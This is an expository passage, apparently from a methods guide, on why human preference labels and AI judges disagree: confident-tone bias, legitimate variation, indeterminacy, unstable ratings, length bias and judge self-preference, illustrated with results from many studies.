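People who review labels may have the same weaknesses as the people who made them, such as being swayed by a confident tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A hidden instruction sometimes told the model to be authoritative and persuasive, and sometimes to be cautious, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowd workers marked factual errors, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked a subset themselves. These are the shares of responses in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

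| Tone of the response | Crowd workers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more confident, the crowd workers found fewer errors and the authors found more. The authors checked only about 50 to 60 responses for each tone and don't claim to be unbiased, so the true error rates are uncertain. But the gap between the two groups on assertive responses is far too wide to be due to chance. The crowd workers evidently took a confident tone as a sign that the facts were right.

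If a labeller chooses a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, a reviewer with the same bias will uphold the label and wrongly count the disagreement as a model error. Suppose that 60 of the 213 label errors in the running example have this cause and reviewers uphold all of them. They would report 153 label errors among 325 disagreements, or 47%, and conclude that the model was wrong in most cases, when in fact the label was wrong in most of them. Blinding can't prevent this, because reviewers still see the tone of each response.

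Reviewers can agree closely and still share a bias like this. In an earlier experiment in the same study, crowd workers agreed with each other fairly well about factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa.

Adding more people who read quickly doesn't help much either, and two people with the right knowledge and enough time are better adjudicators than a crowd. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* also hired three crowd workers for each of 400 examples. The researchers rejected 49.2% of the submissions as careless or invalid, and agreement among the rest was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.07. Of the examples that all three workers called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original and the corrected labels. Workers who had done more examples were more accurate, perhaps because they had learned the task or because careful people stayed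 longer.

Hosking and colleagues found two other habits that affect how to design the form. When they showed crowd workers some responses written for a different prompt, the workers rightly gave them low marks for relevance. But their bad overall impression also led them to mark the responses down for factual errors, which don't depend on the prompt. Checking for errors also affected overall ratings. People who first checked a response for a list of errors gave overall ratings that followed those errors more closely than other people's ratings did.

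It makes sense to ask reviewers for their overall verdict first and their reasons afterwards, unless the original labellers also worked through a checklist. The form can require a source for each factual claim that decides the verdict, since reviewers are harder to sway by tone while they are looking something up. Before reviewing starts, researchers can also test reviewers on pairs with the same factual error planted in a confident response and a hesitant one.

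### What a checkable answer can settle

Tasks with known answers avoid much of this trouble. Tan and colleagues argue that judges should compare responses first on whether they follow the instruction, then on whether they are correct, and only then on whether people like their style. If the question is about the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" beats "1+1=2" because it tries to answer, and "Madrid" beats both even if it is clumsily worded. JudgeBench applies the second standard, correctness. Only one response in each pair reaches the known answer, so a confident tone can't affect the label.

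The checks can still fail. Some of JudgeBench's source datasets check answers by simple text matching, which rejected correct answers with unusual formatting. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check the same responses and removed those on which the two checks differed. These responses were in effect a small disagreement set, and they confirmed by hand that the text matching had failed because of formatting.

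Even when a question has a known answer, it may also be unclear which response is better. For instance, a response can reach the right final answer through bad reasoning, and some questions have more than one defensible answer. JEV and GPT-6 both contradicted the JudgeBench label on 15 pairs. The reviewer found both responses acceptable in 6 of these and neither acceptable in 2.

Checking a response can be as hard as producing one, even when the question has a known answer. In 2025, GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the JudgeBench questions and identified the correct response in 56.6% of the pairs. On programming, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the problems but picked the right program in only 64% of the pairs. Newer models score much higher, but human reviewers face the same difficulty. Reviewers who couldn't have solved a problem themselves will struggle to tell which solution is right, and those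 comparing two programs should run them instead of just reading them.

The main limitation is that all of this concerns correctness. A question such as what to buy a dog for Christmas has no answer key. A researcher who reviews only the checkable disagreements will learn about factual and logical errors, but not about whether the model overrates length, flattery or refusals. HaluEval's labels were wrong in 28 of the 32 cases where GPT-6 disagreed with them, but those labels concerned whether a short text supports a short answer. The figure cannot be used to estimate how often labels are wrong when people choose between two pieces of advice.

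Many preference pairs contain claims that a reviewer can check. For example, two replies about a medicine may differ in the dose they recommend as well as in length and warmth. The reviewer can look up the dose first, and if one reply has it dangerously wrong, length and warmth hardly matter. If both have it right, the verdict depends on what the person asking would have wanted.

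## Cases with no single right answer

A reviewer may find no winner between two responses for either of two reasons. In a close call, the responses are so similar in quality that the labels are almost random. In legitimate variation, labellers choose differently because they want different things. For example, if two replies about a medicine both give the right dose, one user may want the short reply and another the reassuring one. Neither case is a label error, because careful review under the same instructions would not reverse the label.

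Noise in the ordinary sense shrinks as measurements accumulate, but researchers often use the word for all three cases. Suppose 100 people label a pair again. If the original label was a slip, perhaps 90 of them choose the other response, which makes the better response clear. On a close call, about 50 choose each, and it hardly matters which response gets the label. If 60 want brevity and 40 want detail, a thousand more votes will only measure that split more precisely. The split also depends as much on the voters as on the responses, so another group might divide 40 to 60.

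Suppose 325 disagreements consist of 75 model errors, 100 label errors, 75 close calls and 75 cases of legitimate variation. Someone who counts everything except the model errors as noise will report that 77% of these labels are bad, although only 31% are wrong. Reversing all 250 supposedly noisy labels would correct 100 of them, but it would also replace one arbitrary choice with another in the 75 close calls and overrule valid judgments in the 75 cases of legitimate variation.

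### What labellers disagree about

*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces unreliable labels in a sample of the helpful-and-harmless data to six sources. The table gives an example of each. Its last two columns show how often each source occurred among pairs on which the paper's own annotators disagreed, and among pairs on which they agreed that both responses were bad.

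| Source | Example | Low-agreement pairs | "Both bad" pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller's mistake | The board-games pair | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question without context | Things to do in San Diego: Legoland and the zoo, or shops and craft beer | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | Software that reads e-books aloud: ask about the budget first, or name products at once | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds | Meeting people in a new city: offer to find a service that can help, or digress about sociologists | 37% | 0% |
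| Harmful advice in both | Robbing a neighbour's house: both replies help with the plan | 0% | 39% |
| False or irrelevant content in both | A joke about the number seven: neither reply understands it | 4% | 36% |

Labellers can legitimately disagree when a question is subjective or when they use different criteria, and these cases account for 57% of the low-agreement pairs. Pairs with two harmful or two useless replies are mostly close calls. Pairs where labellers apply different thresholds are harder to classify. In the new-city example, a strict labeller would call both replies useless, while a lenient one would slightly prefer the chosen reply. They hardly disagree about the replies, so many such pairs are probably close calls too.

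The 2% for mistakes doesn't mean that mistakes are rare in the data. When a label is plainly wrong, new annotators will agree with each other that it is wrong, so the pair won't count as low-agreement. Selecting pairs on which people disagree mostly finds differences in taste. Far more errors turn up among pairs where every reward model contradicts the human label, as in the earlier study by Yeh, Tao and colleagues.

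*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used two larger datasets for which the researchers had every labeller's choice. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four labellers each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 with three to five. The paper calls a pair diverging if labellers preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. The researchers sorted samples of these pairs by hand into ten categories of cause. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

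| What labellers disagreed about | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | "Pretend you are" a database server: describe it or act it out | 20% | 22% |
| Length | Gold or silver necklace as a gift: 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two styles of hot pot compared: numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two nonsense-verse recipes for refried beans | 14% | 22% |
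| Technical level | Schrödinger's cat, with or without the history of quantum theory | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Physical discipline for pets: reject the idea or list methods | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | A garbled sum: decline or attempt it | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Ideas for a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways to refuse | Gentle or blunt correction of a loaded question | 20% | 0% |
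| Errors in a response | A false claim about an algorithm | 14% | 24% |

This taxonomy has no category for labellers' mistakes. The closest is errors in a response, which labellers may disagree about for two reasons. One labeller may have missed a false claim that another caught, which is a label error if the claim should have decided the label. Or both may have noticed the claim and disagreed about how much it mattered. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most divergence reflects individual preferences rather than annotator error, and the figures from Yeh and colleagues support this conclusion.

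For both taxonomies, researchers read pairs of replies and inferred why people might differ. Their inferences could be wrong, since a labeller who rejected a reply seven times as long as the other may have had a reason other than its length. When three members of Zhang's team categorised the same examples, their agreement was just under 0.6 (kappa), so even identifying plausible reasons is partly a matter of judgement.

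A model's margin is little help in finding legitimate variation. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small margins pick out the pairs on which people strongly diverge. They used AUROC, the chance that a random diverging pair ranks as more divisive than a random pair from the rest. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues also trained models to predict the spread of opinions as well as the average, and these reached a modest 0.58 to 0.65.

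AI judges were similarly decisive. On MultiPref, one judge picked a winner in 73% of the pairs on which people agreed and 74% of those on which they disagreed, but in only 43% of those that most people called a tie. A judge's ties can therefore help identify close calls, but its firm verdicts still include pairs on which people legitimately disagree. Those verdicts can also consistently favor one kind of response. When people were divided between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%.

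### Same observations, different priorities

People who choose different responses may still see the same strengths and weaknesses in them. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea, though mainly with AI judges. It asked 21 judges which response was better overall in each of 50,013 pairs from 17 public datasets, and which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail or factual accuracy. Each judge got every attribute question twice, with the two responses in opposite orders, for a total of 182.7 million queries. The main comparison used only answers that named the same response both times, and left out two judges that were very sensitive to order.

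When two of the remaining 19 judges chose the same winner, they agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons, and they still agreed on 85.9% when they chose different winners. For one pair of responses about home workouts, the judges split 8 to 11 over which was better. All 19 found response B more specific, and the 18 that gave consistent answers all found response A more insightful.

To measure priorities, Cao and colleagues fitted a formula to each judge's choices:

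P(judge prefers A) ≈ σ( b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇ )

Each d records which response has more of an attribute, each w is the weight that the judge's choices imply for that attribute, and b is a constant. Suppose d is 1 if A has more and −1 if B does, and b is zero. For the workout pair, a judge with a weight of 0.9 on insight and 0.5 on specificity has a total of 0.4, which gives a 60% probability of choosing A. Swapping the two weights gives 40%. The judges' real priorities look like stable traits, because Cao and colleagues got nearly the same weights for each judge from different halves of the data, while the weights differed a good deal between judges, with an average correlation of about 0.6.

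Agreement averaged 85.9%, but it was much lower on some of the attributes that matter most. Where judges chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time and on the correctness of the final answer 66.0% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Different priorities can't explain why two judges each call a different response more accurate, so a reviewer should check the facts in those cases. A judge may also rate a response as more accurate because it prefers that response overall, much as Hosking's crowd workers let a poor overall impression affect their search for factual errors.

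Differences in priorities may not explain all the remaining disagreement. Cao and colleagues looked at cases in which two judges had answered at least 20 of the same attribute questions and agreed on every one. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases.

The evidence about people is limited to seven raters who judged 23 hand-picked cases, 21 of which the AI judges had disputed. On those 21, the raters agreed with each other on 57.6% of overall choices and 92.8% of attribute comparisons. This shows that people can agree on how the attributes compare and still disagree on the winner, but the sample can't establish how often that happens.

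In a further experiment, more directly relevant to disagreement sets, Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute answers unchanged and refitted the weights to match the datasets' own labels. Some of these labels came from people and others from AI or answer keys. Average agreement with labels not used in the fitting rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, so changing only the weights removed about a sixth of the disagreements. This doesn't show that the labels' priorities are better, because refitted weights also copy any bias the labellers had.

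### What a forced choice hides

A single labeller may also find both responses reasonable. If the labeller must pick one, the pair can end up in the disagreement set even though the labeller and the judge would each have accepted the other's pick.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study this problem under the name of indeterminacy. Their model treats the recorded choices on an item as the result of three steps:

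recorded choices = F × E × θ

θ holds the shares of people who, after careful thought, would accept only A, only B, or either. E is a table of probabilities for the mistakes that change some of those answers, and F gives the probabilities with which people who accept either response pick A or B. Legitimate variation belongs in θ and label error in E. F creates disagreement between people who don't really disagree.

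Nobody can reverse the last step from the recorded choices alone. Suppose 60 of 100 people choose A, and a judge chooses B. If those 60 would accept only A and the other 40 only B, the judge has chosen an answer that 60 people reject. The recorded choices would be the same if all 100 would accept either answer and the 60 merely leaned towards A when forced to choose, but then nobody would reject the judge's answer. Guerdan and colleagues prove that this ambiguity remains even if nobody makes mistakes, unless the form has a separate option for every combination of acceptable answers.

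The size of the disagreement set also depends on how the labeller and the judge break ties. When both would accept either response on 200 pairs, picking at random produces about 100 disagreements. If both pick the longer response 80% of the time, the number falls to 64. If the labeller picks the longer response 80% of the time and the judge picks the shorter one 80% of the time, it rises to 136. The judge will have chosen the shorter response in 128 of those 136, which looks like a strong bias towards brevity. The judge does tend to pick shorter responses, but this doesn't harm the user because both responses in each pair are acceptable.

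In a case study on toxic comments, where the labels are ratings and not preferences, the choice of the best judge depended on information the labels left out. Guerdan and colleagues compared five models as judges of online comments whose raters each had to pick one option. Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed best with the raters' most common answer, but the data did not show how many of the raters who picked "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". If 20% would have, Sonnet's decisions about which comments to suppress matched the raters' on 68% of comments, and no other model did better. If 30% would have, Sonnet's figure fell to 55%, while Mistral Small reached 84%. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the final version of this work, extended the comparison to 11 rating tasks and nine models, and found that a judge chosen with forced-choice ratings could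 be up to 31% worse than one chosen with fuller ratings.

The remedy is to let labellers mark every answer they find reasonable. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, one rating per item on such a form was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on a form that left options out. For response pairs, the four-option form that Yeh and colleagues used largely lets labellers do this.

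### Labels that change when the same person answers again

More options help only if labellers have a settled view to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, because the respondent answers without having a real opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the labels used to train chatbots contain many non-attitudes.

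Ghafouri and colleagues looked at PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot replies on a scale up to 100. In 44 cases, the same person scored identical replies to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They sorted these cases by likely cause.

| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: nothing to have a view about | 25 | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
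| Preference made up on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Failure of the rating process, such as careless reading | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Real view, not yet settled | 1 | Agreement with a remark about people who lead insurrections scored 63 and 85 |

These 44 cases are in the table because the scores differed, so they can't show how common instability is. As a rough guide, among 683 cases in which one person scored the same or nearly the same exchange twice, the scores differed by 15 points or more in 136, or about 20%. The researchers inferred the causes from the content, and the person who gave the neutral reply 54 may simply have been tired. A 33-point change in one response's score also doesn't always change which of two responses a person prefers.

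Ghafouri and colleagues also tested sensitivity to wording in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. They found three pairs of prompts with nearly the same meaning, and the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently. The percentage could easily be different for other prompts, since it comes from only three pairs.

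Leaving out the less consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, though removing raters at random would also have reversed some narrow majorities. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency did not average out across the group. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that unstable labels bias the result towards permissiveness. They may be right, but someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select strict raters instead of reliable ones.

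*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) avoids some of these difficulties by using actual response pairs. In its experiment, 33 graduate students labelled 720 pairs from the helpful-and-harmless data, with two students labelling each pair. They scored each response separately from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the two responses, with "no preference" allowed.

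| Comparison | Same verdict | Opposite verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, scoring and choosing | 60% | 12% |
| Two people, both choosing | 59% | 19% |
| Two people, both scoring | 54% | 14% |

When a student switched formats, their two verdicts matched about as often as the verdicts of two students using the same format. Outright reversals were only slightly rarer within one student than between two. Much of the apparent difference between people may therefore come from the format and the occasion.

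Most pairs that provoked strong disagreement in one format did not do so in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few pairs are ambiguous regardless of format. This conclusion is weaker than it looks because only two students answered each pair. If both answer a hard pair almost at random, their answers may be far apart on one day and close together on another, even though the pair is equally hard both times.

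### What repeated labels can tell apart

Asking one person twice and asking two people once provide different information. Let p be the probability that a particular person chooses response A on a given occasion. That person makes the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². Two people with probabilities p and q agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Averaged over many people, and provided that the answers are independent, the first rate exceeds the second by

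2 × (variance of p between people)

The gap is zero if everyone has the same leaning and grows as their tastes diverge. In the table, the dataset's only label for the pair marks B as better.

| What is really going on | Same person repeats a choice | Two people agree | New labels that favour B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close call: everyone chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Legitimate variation: half always want A, half always want B | 100% | 50% | 50% |
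| Label error: A is better, and everyone picks it 90% of the time | 82% | 82% | 10% |
| Correct label: B is better, and everyone picks it 90% of the time | 82% | 82% | 90% |
| Common mistake: A is better, but everyone picks B 90% of the time | 82% | 82% | 90% |

With one label per pair, all five rows look the same, and the pair enters the disagreement set whenever the model prefers A. New labels from other people distinguish a label error from a close call, but distinguishing a close call from legitimate variation requires repeat labels from the same people. No number of labels can distinguish the last two rows, so a researcher also needs someone who can check the facts.

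Real tastes are rarely so firm. If half of the labellers choose A 80% of the time and the other half choose B 80% of the time, a person repeats a choice 68% of the time and two people agree 50% of the time. A few repeats on one pair also prove little. If two people each label a pair twice, they will each stick to a different response on 12.5% of pure close calls and on half of the pairs where firm tastes are evenly divided, so this result is only four-to-one evidence for legitimate variation. It makes more sense to compare the rates of repetition and agreement over a whole group of disagreements, such as those where the responses differ mainly in length. Leaving several days between the labels and reshuffling the pairs makes people less likely to repeat an answer from memory.

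A consistent labeller may still have misunderstood the task. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass any test of consistency. That person's labels are errors if the instructions defined helpfulness some other way, but if the instructions left the word open, differences between labellers are legitimate. Researchers can ask labellers what they took the word to mean. Missing context is also easy to test for. If people mostly choose Legoland once they are told that the visitor to San Diego has two small children, their earlier disagreement was about who was asking.

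### How pooled labels flatter a judge

Reducing several labels to a majority vote or a median also distorts comparisons between people and AI judges. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that measuring agreement with this pooled label can make a judge look better than people on the items that people dispute. The paper's data are ratings of software documentation and code, not preferences between responses.

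A median, like a majority vote, is easier to agree with than any one person. Six people rated how well 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to changes in code, explained the reason for the change. On the half that the raters disputed most, GPT-4's agreement with their median was 0.63, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the raters' agreement with each other was 0.40. But when He and colleagues compared each rater with the median of the other five, the raters' agreement rose to 0.57, and the remaining difference from GPT-4 could have been due to chance.

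Selecting items because people disagreed on them distorts the comparison further. If a set contains only response pairs on which two labellers made opposite choices, the labellers' agreement with each other is zero. Any judge that has to pick a side agrees with exactly one of them on each pair, so even random choices appear to match people better than people match each other.

He and colleagues demonstrated this with summaries of computer code, each rated by three people. On the summaries whose content ratings were most disputed, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median rating was 0.41 to 0.45, while agreement among the raters was close to zero. They then put one of the raters in the judge's place and let the other two determine which summaries counted as disputed. The human judge led by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo on the same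 summaries. GPT-4-turbo's higher agreement was therefore not evidence that it judged better than the raters.

Across all items, the judges rated best in earlier studies agreed with the pooled labels less than a held-out person did, although the gap on code readability could have been due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better.

The pairs in a disagreement set are also selected by disagreement, in this case between the model and the human label. Finding out whether people or the model judge these pairs better requires new labels from people whose votes did not help select the pairs. He et al. did this for the commit messages. They used three raters to identify the disputed messages and compared GPT-4 with the other three, and GPT-4's lead shrank to 0.03.

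## Finding systematic model errors in the set

After separating the model errors from the label errors, reviewers can check whether the model errors have a common cause. They will easily see patterns in the disagreements, such as an apparent preference for long responses, lists, or polite refusals. They need to compare the disagreements with other pairs before calling any of these patterns a bias, because some patterns run through the whole dataset and others appear only because the pairs are hard.

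### Comparing disagreements with agreements

For example, *BA-DPO* (2026) reports how often people chose the longer response in MultiPref, the dataset with four labellers per pair. Excluding ties, one response was at least 1.5 times as long as the other in about 59% of judgments, and people chose the longer one in 73% of those. The table applies these rates to the running example of 1,000 pairs, but the split between the two sets is invented.

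| Lengths and the model's choice | Agreement set | Disagreement set |
|---|---|---|
| Similar lengths | 277 | 133 |
| Clear difference, model chose the longer | 358 | 120 |
| Clear difference, model chose the shorter | 40 | 72 |
| Total | 675 | 325 |

The two responses clearly differ in length in 59% of the disagreement set (192 of 325 pairs) and 59% of the agreement set (398 of 675 pairs), so such differences don't make disagreement any more likely. Someone who read only the disagreement set would miss this and might conclude that differences in length cause model errors.

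The model chose the longer response in 81% of the 590 pairs with a clear difference, and the labellers did so in 73%. This gap comes entirely from the 192 disagreements, since both made the same choices in the agreement set. In the disagreements, the model chose the longer response 120 times and the labellers 72 times. If both favoured longer responses equally, the disagreements would divide about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand.

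Comparing how often the model contradicts each kind of label greatly exaggerates its bias toward longer responses. The model contradicted 75% of the labels that favoured the shorter response (120 of 160) and only 17% of those that favoured the longer one (72 of 430), but two people who chose the longer response equally often would also show a large gap. If each independently chose it on 73% of pairs, the second would contradict the first on 73% of the pairs where the first chose the shorter response, and on 27% of the rest.

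None of this shows whether the model or the labellers are wrong, because the labellers may overrate length themselves. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a test in which a language model followed a rule of preferring longer responses and reproduced about 57% of the human labels in two large datasets. A model that favours length less than its labellers do might be the better judge. To find out, a researcher can repeat the comparison on reviewed pairs, including controls from the agreement set, and check whether the model errs more often when the reviewers preferred the shorter response.

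Pooling different kinds of data can also create a pattern. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, JEV, the cheap commercial judge, seemed to do worse on longer inputs when all the benchmarks were combined. Much of this came from the mix of benchmarks, because some of the hardest items were also long. On RewardBench alone, JEV trailed GPT-6 by 1 percentage point on the shortest third of items and led by 1 point on the longest third. JEV did fall further behind on the longest third of JudgeBench, but it didn't favor long answers there. When the two answers differed in length, it picked the longer one 46% of the time, and the longer one was correct 50% of the time.

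### SEAL, step by step

*SEAL*, a 2024 study of the helpful-and-harmless data, compared disagreements with agreements on a large scale. Its reward models had only 435 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but its procedure is still a usable template.

Revel and colleagues first scored all 160,800 pairs with two versions of the OpenAssistant reward model, one trained on these labels and an earlier one that wasn't. Each pair had one of four outcomes, depending on whether each model agreed with the human label. The last column shows how often GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label when it had a preference.

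| Outcome | Earlier model | Later model | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agrees with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed aligned | agrees | agrees | 48% | 86% |
| Became aligned | disagrees | agrees | 26% | 74% |
| Stayed misaligned | disagrees | disagrees | 18% | 34% |
| Reversed | agrees | disagrees | 8% | 47% |

The later model's disagreement set consists of the pairs that stayed misaligned and those that reversed, which together make up 26% of the data. The abstract instead describes this figure as the disagreement rate in the parts of the data where language models rejected the human label. The table supports the description in the body of the paper, since the two groups' percentages, 18% and 8%, are both shares of all pairs. If GPT-4 Turbo was undecided equally often in all four groups, the reward model's disagreement rate was probably about 54% where GPT-4 Turbo preferred the rejected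 response.

GPT-4 Turbo then marked each text for 19 features. The training was meant to reward two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 included eloquence, positive sentiment and sexually explicit content. Revel and colleagues estimated how much each feature added to a text's score when the others stayed the same. Harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85 points before training on the helpful-and-harmless data and raised it by 2.09 afterwards. The training reduced the bonus for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81 but did not remove it.

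Finally, they used logistic regression to find out which features went with disagreement. In simplified form, with p for the probability that the reward model contradicts the label:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a + Σ ( c × feature in chosen response + d × feature in rejected response )

Each feature is 1 if the text has it and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum covers all the features. If d were 0.5 for eloquence, eloquence in the rejected response would multiply the odds of disagreement by about 1.65, raising a 26% chance to 37%. The regression uses all the pairs, so it already compares the disagreement set with the agreement set. It also separates the effects of features that tend to occur together, such as eloquence and helpfulness, which simple counts can't do.

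The regression linked disagreement to good rejected responses and bad chosen ones. Wrong labels would explain this, and also why GPT-4 Turbo so often agreed with the reward model on the pairs that stayed misaligned. A bias that the two models share, such as overrating politely worded refusals, would also explain both.

The 34% could result from very different rates of label error. If GPT-4 Turbo picks the better response on 86% of these pairs and errs independently of the reward model, 72% of the labels are wrong. But it might repeat 60% of the reward model's errors, which is the overlap that Kim and colleagues found between language models on multiple-choice questions. In that case, if it is still right on 86% of the pairs that the reward model gets right, only 23% of the labels are wrong.

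The regression isn't independent evidence and can't settle the question, because its features include the helpfulness and harmlessness marks that Revel and colleagues used to derive GPT-4 Turbo's preference between two responses. GPT-4 Turbo also gave both responses the same marks on 73% of pairs, so most of the dataset has no model preference to compare with the human label.

Human relabelling of the same dataset gives some support to the bad-labels explanation. Yeh and colleagues had people relabel a small sample of the pairs where eight reward models all contradicted the label, and the relabellers found many plain mistakes. Bad labels therefore probably account for a good part of the 18%, at least where one response is clearly better. In the reversed group, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label about half the time, as expected if those pairs were close calls. A blind human review of a few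 hundred of the roughly 29,000 pairs that stayed misaligned would have given better evidence about the labels than a second model could.

### When a judge prefers its own answers

People often suspect AI judges of favouring their own writing. In a disagreement set, this would show up as a judge choosing its own responses, or those of its developer's other models, where people chose a competitor's. GPT-5.1's 12-point preference for responses from OpenAI's models looks like an example, but differences in refusals may explain some of it. Wedgwood and colleagues found that in about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI response and people didn't, the two responses also differed in whether they refused an inappropriate request.

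Earlier studies tried to isolate self-preference by counting how often a judge votes for its own answer when that answer is wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out that this measure is flawed because it uses only questions the judge answered incorrectly, and a judge that doesn't know the answer will often vote for a wrong one whoever wrote it. The difficulty of these questions therefore inflates the measure. The disagreement set is similarly full of hard pairs.

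Their control works like this:

1. Find a question that the judge answered wrongly and another model, the opponent, answered correctly.
2. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer over the opponent's.
3. Replace the judge's answer with a wrong answer to the same question from a third model, and record the probability that the judge votes for that.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

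On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B voted for its own wrong answers 52.8% of the time and for other models' wrong answers about 42.5% of the time. The difference of 10.3 percentage points is its self-preference, the part of the preference associated with authorship.

Over 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured bias. With the control applied, about half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant preference. The judges were about as uncertain when the wrong answer was their own as when it was another model's. This suggests that question difficulty caused most of the bad votes.

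The average hides large differences between judges, as these results show.

| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Gemma 2 27B, mathematics | 42.7% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, open-ended instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
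| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for other models'. Negative results like this can offset positive ones in an average, so the 89.6% average doesn't mean that each judge has only a tenth of the bias people thought it had. Larger models tended to keep more of their bias, though some of the samples are small: Qwen2.5 72B gave only 20 wrong answers in mathematics.

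The control also changed which judges looked worst. On code, Qwen2.5 72B had one of the lowest rates before the correction and the highest afterwards. A developer who relied on the uncorrected figures would have tried to fix the wrong judges. An earlier study had recommended having a judge reason before its verdict, but this did not reliably help, and some Qwen models showed more self-preference when they reasoned first.

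The remaining effect may have causes other than a preference for the judge's own writing. The third model's answer may be more obviously wrong than the judge's, although Roytburg and colleagues got consistent results when they used only answers with the same mistake. On the open-ended tasks, the labels for which response was worse came from other language models, which have their own biases. A judge may also prefer a style it happens to write in, and would then favour any model that writes the same way.

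The same swap works on a disagreement set. Suppose reviewers have confirmed 60 errors in which a judge chose its own response over a better one. The researcher replaces the judge's response in each pair with another model's response that reviewers rated equally poor, then asks the judge to choose again. If the judge still picks the poor response in 50 of the 60 pairs, authorship explains few of the errors.

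### Questions the judge cannot answer

Many of a judge's errors come from questions that are too hard for it, so its errors are worth sorting by whether it could have answered the question itself. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues did this in *No Free Labels* (2025, revised April 2026), using labels of correctness rather than preference. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions on business and finance, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people then marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct, incorrect or unsure.

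The judges saw pairs of responses, one correct and one incorrect, and had to pick the correct one. They did this without a reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, or with a correct answer written by a person. The table shows the agreement beyond chance (kappa) between three of the judges and the human markers.

| Judge | Could the judge answer the question? | No reference | Own answer | Human answer |
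|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | no | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | no | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Without a reference, all three judges did much worse on questions they couldn't answer, and Phi-4 did no better than guessing. This was mostly because they lacked the correct answer. When they were given it, they did nearly as well on these questions as on the others (last column), which suggests that the responses weren't much harder to compare, even though the questions are harder in general.

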